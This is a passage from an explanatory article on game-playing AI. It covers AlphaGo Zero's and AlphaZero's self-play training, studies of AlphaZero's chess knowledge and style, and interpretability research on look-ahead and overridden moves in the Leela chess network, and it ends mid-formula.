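IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (2025) reports that the team looked for a programming error the day after the loss and found none. In the fifth game, they were convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again, because its estimate of its chances stayed high when they thought the game was going badly, but it won. The people who built the program could not tell during a game whether a surprising evaluation was an insight or a mistake.

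### Was move 78 sound?

Lee's wedge at move 78 probably does not work against the best reply. AlphaGo answered at K10, but Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional, found that the wedge fails if Black plays at L10 instead, according to a contributor to *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (2018). KataGo's analysis for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) also indicates that the wedge should not have saved White, since Black keeps a comfortable lead afterwards.

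The defence of the move is that Lee was losing anyway. One strong amateur in the 2016 thread accepted that L10 refutes the wedge but still considered the wedge Lee's best choice, because it created the most complicated position and was the most likely to cause an error. L10 was also hard to see. An Younggil, another professional following the game, said he had missed it.

If the wedge was unsound, AlphaGo's search was right to rate it as a poor move for White, and the error was having no good answer ready when Lee played it. A program that spends its search time on likely replies can be right to dismiss an unlikely one and still lose to it, if only one answer works and the program has to find that answer after the move is played.

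KataGo's developer distinguishes between *smooth* and *sharp* positions, and the distinction fits both games. Go programs are far better than people at smooth positions, such as the one where AlphaGo played move 37, in which many moves are reasonable and the choice depends on judgement. They are weakest in sharp positions, where a single line has to be worked out exactly. Human professionals can still occasionally calculate better than the strongest programs in sharp positions, though nobody has better overall judgement than the programs.

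## How search results become habits: self-play and AlphaZero's chess

Silver's remedy for AlphaGo's delusions was more self-play. His team's next Go program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

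The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee already trained its value network on fast games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. The team repeated this step several times. AlphaGo Zero trained its policy on search results too, so a move the program once had to find by searching could become the first one it considered.

### One training cycle

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes a position and returns a probability *p*(*a*) for each move and a value *v*. One cycle of training works like this:

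1. **Search.** In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network and the selection rule described earlier. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. **Turn visits into probabilities.** Each move gets a target probability π(*a*) proportional to *n*(*a*)^(1/τ), where *n*(*a*) is its number of visits. When τ is 1, the targets are simply the visit shares. When τ is close to 0, nearly all the probability goes to the most-visited move. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves, to keep its games varied, and a value near 0 after that.
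3. **Play out the game.** The program draws a move from these probabilities, searches again from the new position, and continues until both sides pass or one resigns. The result, *z*, is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
4. **Fit the network.** Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*.

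The quantity that training reduces, the *loss*, is

ℓ = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its training data. Its weight *c* is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the exploration constant in the selection rule.

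In the rook example, *p* was 70% for the capture, 20% for the pawn push and 10% for the rest, and π was 12%, 83% and 5%. The policy term is then about 1.49, and it would reach its minimum of 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network valued the position at +0.2 and White went on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A training step lowers the network's raw score for the capture and raises its raw score for the push, each roughly in proportion to the gap between *p* and π for that move.

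Each training step used 2,048 positions drawn at random from the program's latest 500,000 self-play games. After every 1,000 steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It had to win more than 55% of them to take over generating self-play games. AlphaZero later dropped this test and always used its newest network.

### Why search improves the policy

If every move in a position had the same value, the selection rule would spread the visits in proportion to the priors. The search would then return the network's own probabilities, and training on them would not improve the policy. The policy improves when the search looks a few moves ahead and finds differences in value that the network could not detect from the position itself, as with the checkmate in the rook example.

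A small calculation shows how this can turn a rare move into a habit. Suppose move A has a prior of 99% and move B, which is slightly better, has a prior of 1%. Each search runs 1,600 simulations with an exploration constant of 1.5, which Braun used in a chess program with the same kind of training. As in the simpler case of the earlier example, every simulation returns a move's true value, and an untried move counts as equal to A. The program first tries B after about 100 simulations. If the network copies the visit shares exactly after each search, B's probability grows as follows.

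| Cycles completed | B better by 0.02 | B better by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 2 | 4% | 89% |
| 3 | 8% | 97% |
| 4 | 15% | over 99% |
| 5 | 25% | over 99% |
| 6 | 38% | over 99% |
| 7 | 51% | over 99% |

An advantage of 0.02 on the scale from −1 to +1 is only one percentage point of winning chances, yet it makes B the network's first choice after seven cycles. If B were instead worse than A by 0.02, its probability would drop to about 0.6% after one cycle and keep falling.

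The columns differ so much because of the exploration bonus. At the end of the search, a move with nearly all the visits still has a bonus of about 1.5/√1,600, or 0.0375. If B's advantage is bigger than this, it outweighs A's bonus, and B collects a large share of the visits however small its prior was, provided the program tries it at all. If the advantage is smaller, B's share grows in each cycle by a factor of about 0.0375/(0.0375 − advantage) while that share is still small. An advantage of 0.02 slightly more than doubles it each cycle.

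Real training is slower and messier, because one network has to fit millions of positions at once and its values contain errors. If the network overrates B, the same mechanism builds a bad habit, which losses in finished games eventually correct. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between improving a policy and measuring how well the improved policy does. AlphaZero uses search to improve the policy, then measures the improvement by playing games with search.

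A self-play search can miss moves with priors far below 1%. The program would first try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 after about 10,000 simulations, but the search stops at 1,600. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors for moves from the current position. The noise falls mostly on a few moves at a time. With the published settings, it lifts any given move's prior above 1% in roughly one search in 50, so over millions of games the program occasionally tries even moves that the network has almost ruled out. The noise would not help a program prepare for a match, but without it a program that learns from its own games could stop discovering anything.

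### Three days of Go

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee. It then won the 100 games between them, played under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48.

AlphaGo Zero had a better network as well as no human data, so this result can't be credited to the absence of human data alone. When the researchers compared designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, had the same design and training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-built features. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games,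 beat Master 89–11. This AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, Master 4,858, and the version that beat Lee 3,739. Most of the gain therefore came with changes that Master shared, and human data was at worst a modest handicap.

The team also trained a network of the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero to predict human moves. On professional games it chose the move actually played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. It was the weaker player all the same, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. (According to the paper's table of errors, the self-play network was better at predicting who would win the professional games, although a sentence in the text has it the other way round.)

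AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, but it agreed with professionals' moves about half the time. The larger network from the 40-day run agreed slightly more often, at 51.3%, so the program did not move steadily further from human play as it got stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play, but these figures support only a weaker claim.

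Its corner play shows both tendencies. *Joseki* are standard corner sequences that Go players have worked out and catalogued over generations. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several. After 10 hours its favourite corner sequence was weak. After 47 hours it most often played an invasion at the 3–3 point, three lines in from each edge, in a form that professionals also use. Later it preferred a new variation. The researchers state that its final choices were previously unknown, which is a fairly strong claim under the historical test because joseki are so well documented.

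After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It learned *ladders* only much later. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board in a long series of forced moves, and a single stone on the far side can decide the outcome. Human beginners learn ladders early because the pattern repeats and they can trace it with a finger. A network without that shortcut has to connect two distant parts of the board or search through dozens of moves, which probably explains the delay.

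### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero applied the same cycle to chess, with small changes such as allowing for draws. In its first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. According to chess24, critics objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had little memory for storing positions it had already examined, ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and had a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time for difficult decisions.

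DeepMind answered with a longer match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of cores as in the computer championship it had won. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

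AlphaZero scored about 57% of the points, with 839 games drawn, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. That lead is smaller than the count of wins and losses suggests, though the many draws in top-level chess compress rating gaps. AlphaZero also won matches that started from common human openings, a match against a newer Stockfish, and one in which it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. A strong opening book helped Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), but Stockfish still lost that match.

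AlphaZero's habits determined which 60,000 positions it searched each second, but the search results could still override them. The researchers published snapshots of one search from the match, taken after 100 simulations and at intervals up to a million. The program considered advancing its c-pawn but eventually advanced its d-pawn.

### The style that players noticed

The fullest study of AlphaZero's games is *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the Women's International Master Natasha Regan, who analysed thousands of them. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the 2018 results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), gives their main observations. AlphaZero's pieces swarm around the opponent's king. It keeps its own pieces active and restricts the opponent's. It also seems to put less weight than other players on *material*, the total value of the pieces on the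 board, and gives some up early for benefits that come much later. The book adds that AlphaZero often advances the pawns at the edges of the board.

In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver described an extreme case in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth. Stockfish's evaluation showed Stockfish winning easily, while AlphaZero's favoured AlphaZero. Silver called AlphaZero's way of judging the position unthinkable by the norms of chess.

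In the announcement, Sadler compares AlphaZero with traditional chess programs, which relied on scoring rules written by people and which, in his view, drifted when a position offered nothing concrete to calculate. Human players had less reason to be surprised. The former world champion Garry Kasparov was pleased that AlphaZero had a dynamic style "much like my own", and Sadler compared the games to the lost notebooks of a great player of the past. Both remarks come from a company's announcement of its own success, yet they play down AlphaZero's originality by suggesting that it revived a kind of attacking chess that earlier programs had neglected.

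The evidence that AlphaZero broke with human theory may be stronger in shogi than in chess. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles, said that AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board, which went against shogi theory and seemed dangerous, yet stayed in control.

### A queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that separates the old and new parts of an AlphaZero idea. The example is a line AlphaZero calculated during a search, not a game it played. White is to move and wants to develop a bishop. A grandmaster who studied the position put the bishop on e3, a natural square, but AlphaZero put it on g5 first.

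The usual values are 9 for a queen, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The last column counts White's gains and losses from the start of the line.

| Moves | What happens | White's material |
|---|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | The bishop attacks a knight, and a black pawn advances to drive it away | 0 |
| 10.Be3 0-0 | The bishop retreats to e3 after all, and Black castles | 0 |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | The players exchange knights | 0 |
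| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes a pawn, and Black's knight moves out of the way of a bishop that now attacks the queen | +1 |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 | White ignores the threat and takes the knight, and Black takes the queen | −5 |
| 14.Bxd4 | White takes the bishop | −2 |

White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, and there is no immediate checkmate. But the white bishop that made the last capture now has an open diagonal towards the black king, and Black has lost the bishop that guarded it. White's capture with the edge pawn has also opened the file leading to Black's pawn on h6.

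White's bishop goes through g5 to draw that pawn to h6. White loses no time by taking two moves to reach e3, because Black also spends a move on the pawn. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better. If White plays the bishop to e3 at once and later makes the same sacrifice, the pawn is still on h7 and White is losing.

Schut and colleagues note that human players have long used bishop moves to provoke this kind of weakness. They suggest that the novelty may be the quiet queen sacrifice that the weakness makes possible four moves later. Queen sacrifices are also old, though rare. Both ideas were therefore familiar, but the grandmaster missed the connection between them.

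### How much of its knowledge is human

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network contains concepts that people would recognise, such as king safety, threats and *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers scored positions from 100,000 human games on these concepts, then tested whether a simple weighted sum of the numbers inside the network could predict each score. They repeated the test for every layer and at many stages of training.

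Many concepts were absent early in training and became predictable after roughly 32,000 of the million training steps. A few, mostly about pawns, never became predictable. The network also detected whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, which suggests that training had built at least one move of look-ahead into the network itself. However, successfully predicting a concept does not prove that the network uses it, because the prediction may rely on something correlated with the concept.

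The researchers tested how well concepts such as material and king safety predicted AlphaZero's evaluations of positions during training. Material became important first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. The values AlphaZero implicitly gave the pieces settled close to the conventional ones. Its later willingness to sacrifice pieces therefore developed from ordinary piece values, not from a failure to learn them.

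Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, described the same order before seeing these measurements. He looked at samples of 100 games between successive stages of the program. The version from 16,000 training steps lost because it misjudged material. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version mainly because it evaluated king safety better. The 128,000-step version could predict which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted its opponent's sacrifices, defended, and won with the extra material.

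AlphaZero arrived at human openings in a different way from people. In the surviving games from before 1800, White almost always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became more common over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues found that it had rediscovered all 12 of the most popular human openings and played them frequently.

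Chance also affected which moves AlphaZero preferred. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points. Two runs gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin defence, a reply to a common opening. People had long considered this reply slightly inferior, until Kramnik made it fashionable at the top level. The other two runs gave almost as much probability to the traditional reply. Both moves are sound, so a single run's preference may be one of several equally good habits rather than a discovery about chess.

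### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Tests for human concepts can only find concepts that people have already named, so Schut and colleagues looked for unnamed ones. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line that the search chose with lines it rejected. They treated any pattern in the network's internal numbers that was consistently stronger along the chosen line as a candidate concept.

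Two filters removed most of the candidates. The researchers first used examples of each concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, and kept only the concepts it could learn and apply to new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped any concept that they could not reconstruct better from positions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of positions in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

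Four grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
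| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

The totals cover all three stages, so each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles. The percentages correspond to improvements of five, three, two and one puzzles, which raised the combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24. All four grandmasters improved, but no comparison group attempted the second set without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned which kinds of moves AlphaZero chooses without becoming better players, since the study did not measure their playing strength.

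In another puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to open the position by advancing a pawn close to its own king, and the grandmaster who studied the line called this "not natural". In the second test, participants sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but played a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which steer them away from moves they would understand if someone showed them.

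This fits the queen sacrifice and suggests what was new in AlphaZero's play. Human players have long attacked the king, made sacrifices and restricted the opponent's pieces (known as *prophylaxis*). With the edge pawns, commentators remarked on how often AlphaZero advanced them. The best candidates for novelty are combinations of familiar ideas: sacrificing so much for so little immediate return, or playing on both sides of the board when a person would concentrate on one. The study's own novelty test cannot settle whether these were new, because it compared AlphaZero with only 17,184 positions sampled from human games.

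Some of these ideas have since entered that record. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) cites research by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta which found that professional players changed their style after DeepMind published AlphaZero's games against Stockfish.

### Ten players in one network

Zahavy and colleagues wanted to know what a single AlphaZero misses by settling on one way of playing. They trained ten players within one network, using an extra input to specify which player the network should play as. Nine earned a bonus when their average piece positions differed from those of their most similar teammate, while the tenth was rewarded only for game results. The bonus shrank to zero once the difference reached a set size, to keep the players from becoming weak just to be different.

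The players developed distinct styles. They castled at different times, for instance, and one tended to develop a bishop to the edge of the board's long diagonal. The results-only player was about 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. Choosing whichever player had the best record in each opening raised the lead to 50 points.

Yet in eight popular openings, even with a reward for variety, the team chose only moves that grandmasters already play, though a few were rare. More search also reduced the variety. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves with 400 simulations each, but only 1.65 with 100,000.

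The researchers also tested an ordinary AlphaZero on two existing sets of puzzles chosen because they confuse chess programs. One set consisted largely of *fortresses*, including some associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. In a fortress, the weaker side cannot lose because the other side has no way to break through, which human players can usually see from the blocked pawns. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 4% of the fortress set and 12% of the other.

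Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its scores rose to 96% and 76%. After training on a random part of the fortress set, it solved 88% of the rest, but after training on one Penrose position, it solved only 12% when tested on another. The training cycle could produce the right habits for these positions, but ordinary self-play had never led the program to anything like them.

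## How well the networks play when the search is removed

AlphaZero's training teaches its network to predict the moves that the search favors, but the full program's winning record does not show how much of its strength comes from the network alone. Researchers have measured this by making networks play without search. The network evaluates the position once, and the program plays the move with the highest probability in the policy.

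### AlphaGo Zero's network on its own

Silver and colleagues tested the larger AlphaGo Zero, from the 40-day run, in a tournament that allowed 5 seconds per move. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, and its network alone had a rating of 3,055.

Under the Elo formula, a player rated *R*₁ should score 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)) per game against a player rated *R*₂. The gap here is 2,130 points, so the lower-rated player should score about one point in every 211,000 games. The same formula gives the network's expected score against the other programs in the tournament.

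| Opponent | Rating | Predicted wins for the network alone |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 37% |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 1.9% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | About 1 in 211,000 |

Nobody has played enough games to check the last two figures, which depend on chains of results against opponents of intermediate strength. The network would almost certainly lose nearly every game against its own full program.

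The network did much better against the version that beat Fan Hui, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. After two years of progress in design and training, a single pass of a network was nearly as strong as that whole program. But the version that beat Lee Sedol would win about 98% of its games against the network alone, so AlphaGo Zero needed search to play at a superhuman level.

A network can agree with its search on most moves and still lose nearly every game. If it makes a losing mistake on 2% of its moves and plays 100 moves per game, it avoids such mistakes in only about 13% of its games.

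Even a small search catches many errors. *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017) reports results from the developer of HiraBot, another Go program. HiraBot's search considered the policy network's top eight moves, then the top four at each further step, and compared the value network's estimates for the final positions. Looking one move ahead added 40 Elo points to the policy network's strength, two moves 148, four moves 374 and six moves 556. The six-move version won 520 of 540 games against the policy network alone. It considered at most 8 × 4^5 = 8,192 lines and took about a second per move. Looking one move ahead already used the value network but helped little, so most of the gain came from considering the replies.

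A search that relies on the policy can also miss good moves that the policy rates as very unlikely. In the thread that Yamashita started, the Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto posted a position in which his program's policy gave 99.9% to one move and 0.1% to another. The program searched, found only bad scores and resigned, although a move whose probability rounded to 0% would have won by half a point. Pascutto said that in practice his program did not search moves that the policy gave less than 0.1%, and that he had found no way to widen the search without weakening the program's play.

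He also ran the program on the position before AlphaGo's move 37. Its policy gave the move a probability of about 1 in 84,000, and its search had visited the move only 421 times by the time it had visited the leading move 1.36 million times. The program would not have played move 37 with or without search, which supports the view that AlphaGo's values mattered as much as its search.

### Go compared with Ms. Pac-Man

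Search helps more in some games than in others. The clearest comparison comes from MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero searches without a simulator by learning to predict how its actions will affect rewards, values and its own later choices, so it can play both video games and board games.

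In Go, MuZero played better as the researchers gave it more time, up to 10 seconds per move, or about 100 times as long as its searches in training. Fortune (2020) reported that increasing the time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds improved its play by about the difference between a strong amateur and a strong professional.

In 57 Atari games, by contrast, MuZero already scored well when it chose actions from its policy alone. More search raised its average score slightly, up to about 100 simulations per move, but much longer searches lowered it a little. In Ms. Pac-Man, search improved on the policy at every stage of training, but by much less than in Go.

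Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's predictions may be less accurate for Atari games, which would make long searches less useful. They also expect planning to help most in games that demand precise calculation. Ms. Pac-Man and Go fit that expectation, since a poor turn in Ms. Pac-Man often loses only some points, while one misjudged exchange in Go can lose the game.

In Ms. Pac-Man, search had a larger effect during training than during play. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with a standard one that uses no search, the system learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. In another test, they varied the number of simulations per move during training but tested every network with 50. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster, though even six per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective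 policy. A policy may therefore need little search during play even though much of its skill came from search during training.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They tested three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. The first version played the policy's top move. The second looked one move ahead, using the network to value the position after each legal move and picking the best. The third ran a tree search with 400 simulations.

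The table gives each version's rating in a tournament between programs and, in brackets, the share of 10,000 chess puzzles it solved. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (56.1%) | 1,992 (82.0%) | 2,470 (95.6%) |
| Leela | 2,292 (88.6%) | 2,418 (95.9%) | 2,858 (99.6%) |

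In chess, search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, the policies alone would score about 2% and 4% against their full programs. These gains are much smaller than the 2,130 points search added to AlphaGo Zero in Go. The figures are not directly comparable, because AlphaGo Zero had 5 seconds per move, enough for thousands of simulations, and draws compress ratings in chess.

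Without search, Leela's value network was rated within 52 points of AlphaZero with search and solved slightly more puzzles. A stronger network can therefore replace a modest search, although adding search still raised Leela's rating by 440 points.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own chess networks, which are *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. The program plays the legal move for which the network predicts the highest estimate.

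The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it was not just recalling answers. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs.

The researchers offer three possible reasons for the difference:

- **Unfinished wins.** The training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, whether it took three moves or ten. In a winning position, the network may therefore switch between plans without completing any of them. Humans often resign such games, but programs play on and sometimes escape.
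- **Separate groups of players.** Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two ratings may not be on the same scale.
- **Tactical mistakes.** The network makes occasional errors, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

Ruoss and colleagues describe a rating of 2,895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, consider "master" more accurate, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has evaluated such networks in games with long time limits. The network also had a little help from search. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program used Stockfish to choose among them.

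The network learned to approximate the results of a search without running one. Each number in its training data came from Stockfish searching for 50 milliseconds. The network was still rated below Stockfish, which had a rating of 2,711 in the same tournament. Leela's policy similarly learned to reproduce the share of visits each move received in tree searches. These experiments show how much a network can learn from search results, but they don't show how well it could play if it had been trained without search.

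### Look-ahead inside the network

A network could approximate a search by learning a very large number of rules of thumb, such as which squares are good for a knight. It could also learn to work through future moves within a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found evidence that Leela's policy network does some of this look-ahead (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024).

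This network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists at every layer. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its numbers should contain information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move. The researchers looked for this information in three ways.

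**Patching** tests which squares hold information the network needs. The researchers ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board (for example, with one piece removed) where the solution no longer worked. They then copied the numbers for a single square at a single layer from the second run into the first. Copying the square of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so this would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

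*Ablation* means switching off part of the network. In a transformer, *attention heads* pass information between positions, which here are squares of the board. The researchers found one head that often passed information from the square of the third move to that of the first, as if carrying the result of the rook move back to the knight move. They ablated that one connection by setting it to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had much less effect.

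Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers cut the connections leading out of the third move's square only in heads that matched the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces made little difference, so the network seems to compute what the piece would do once it arrived.

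Probing tests whether the future move can be read from the network's numbers. The researchers trained a simple model to predict the square of the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they applied the same method to a network with random parameters.

Patching and ablation provide stronger evidence than probing, because they change the network's answer. All three experiments used only difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies considerably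 between positions.

The network can therefore do some calculation even without search. But it uses the same 15 layers for every position, whereas a tree search can spend more time on difficult positions and follow a sequence of moves as far as its computing limit allows.

### Winning moves that the network overrides

The network may find the right move internally and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) reads out the move the same Leela network would choose after each layer, by skipping the remaining layers' updates and feeding that layer's output into the part of the network that produces the policy.

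In a tournament between these partial networks, ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1,082 after 11 layers, 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 for the full network. The network's ranking of the moves after the middle layers was almost unrelated to its final ranking, so the final ranking did not emerge gradually.

In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at a middle layer but not at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Their selection rules yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network instead chose a quiet move, which neither captures anything nor gives check.

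The middle layers might have picked the right moves by luck or by a simple rule. To check, the researchers repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns, though the effects of patching and ablation were somewhat smaller. In one puzzle, cutting the single connection from the third move to the first reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network's choice of move also conflicted with its own evaluations in 97% of the puzzles, where it assigned a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose.

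The researchers attribute this to the last layers favouring safe play. They measured how strongly each layer's preferred moves affected features such as king safety and threats, and found that later layers gave more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then *steered* the network by shifting its internal numbers after layer 13 (counting from zero) in the direction that reduced this weight. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

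On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network now solved 62% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also 34% of those it had not solved at any layer. Some of the benefit must come from making the network more aggressive, which helps because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices and checks. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is the better evidence that steering let the network play answers it had already found.

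Caution usually helps, though. The last layer, where most of the overriding happens, adds about 600 rating points in full games. Miłosz and colleagues trained a newer Leela network directly on puzzle solutions, which raised its accuracy on other puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%. But its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored only 22% in 1,000 games against the original. The gains from steering on puzzles therefore don't establish that a steered network would win more games.

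Ordinary search solves nearly all the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in self-play training, with its original settings, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles and an average of 93.1% of the visits. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to favour the solution, but they probably never did. The network learned its preference for cautious moves from the positions it did see, and applied it to positions where those moves were wrong. Leela also finds the correct moves when it plays with search, but it needs more simulations because the final layer gives them low priors.

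### Training a network without search

Miłosz and colleagues tested whether a network could correct such habits through self-play without tree search. They started from the newer Leela network, which was rated 2,374 without search and already incorporated the results of many earlier searches.

The network played both sides, picking moves at random according to its policy, with less randomness in positions that were already decided. After each move, the program compared the network's value for the new position with its value for the old one. If a player's expected score rose from 0.50 to 0.65, the move received a credit of +0.15, and training raised its probability. Training lowered the probability of moves that reduced the player's expected score.

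This method can easily narrow a policy too much. Moves that do well get played more often, while a move whose probability has dropped to zero is never played again, so training can't make it more likely. When the researchers trained the network with nothing to prevent this, one sequence of four opening moves, two by each side, ended up with 99.9% of the probability.

To keep other moves in play, their preferred version adds a penalty that depends on the original policy *p*₀ and the new policy *p*:

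penalty = Σ *p*₀(*a*) log(*p*₀(*a*)/*p*(*a*))

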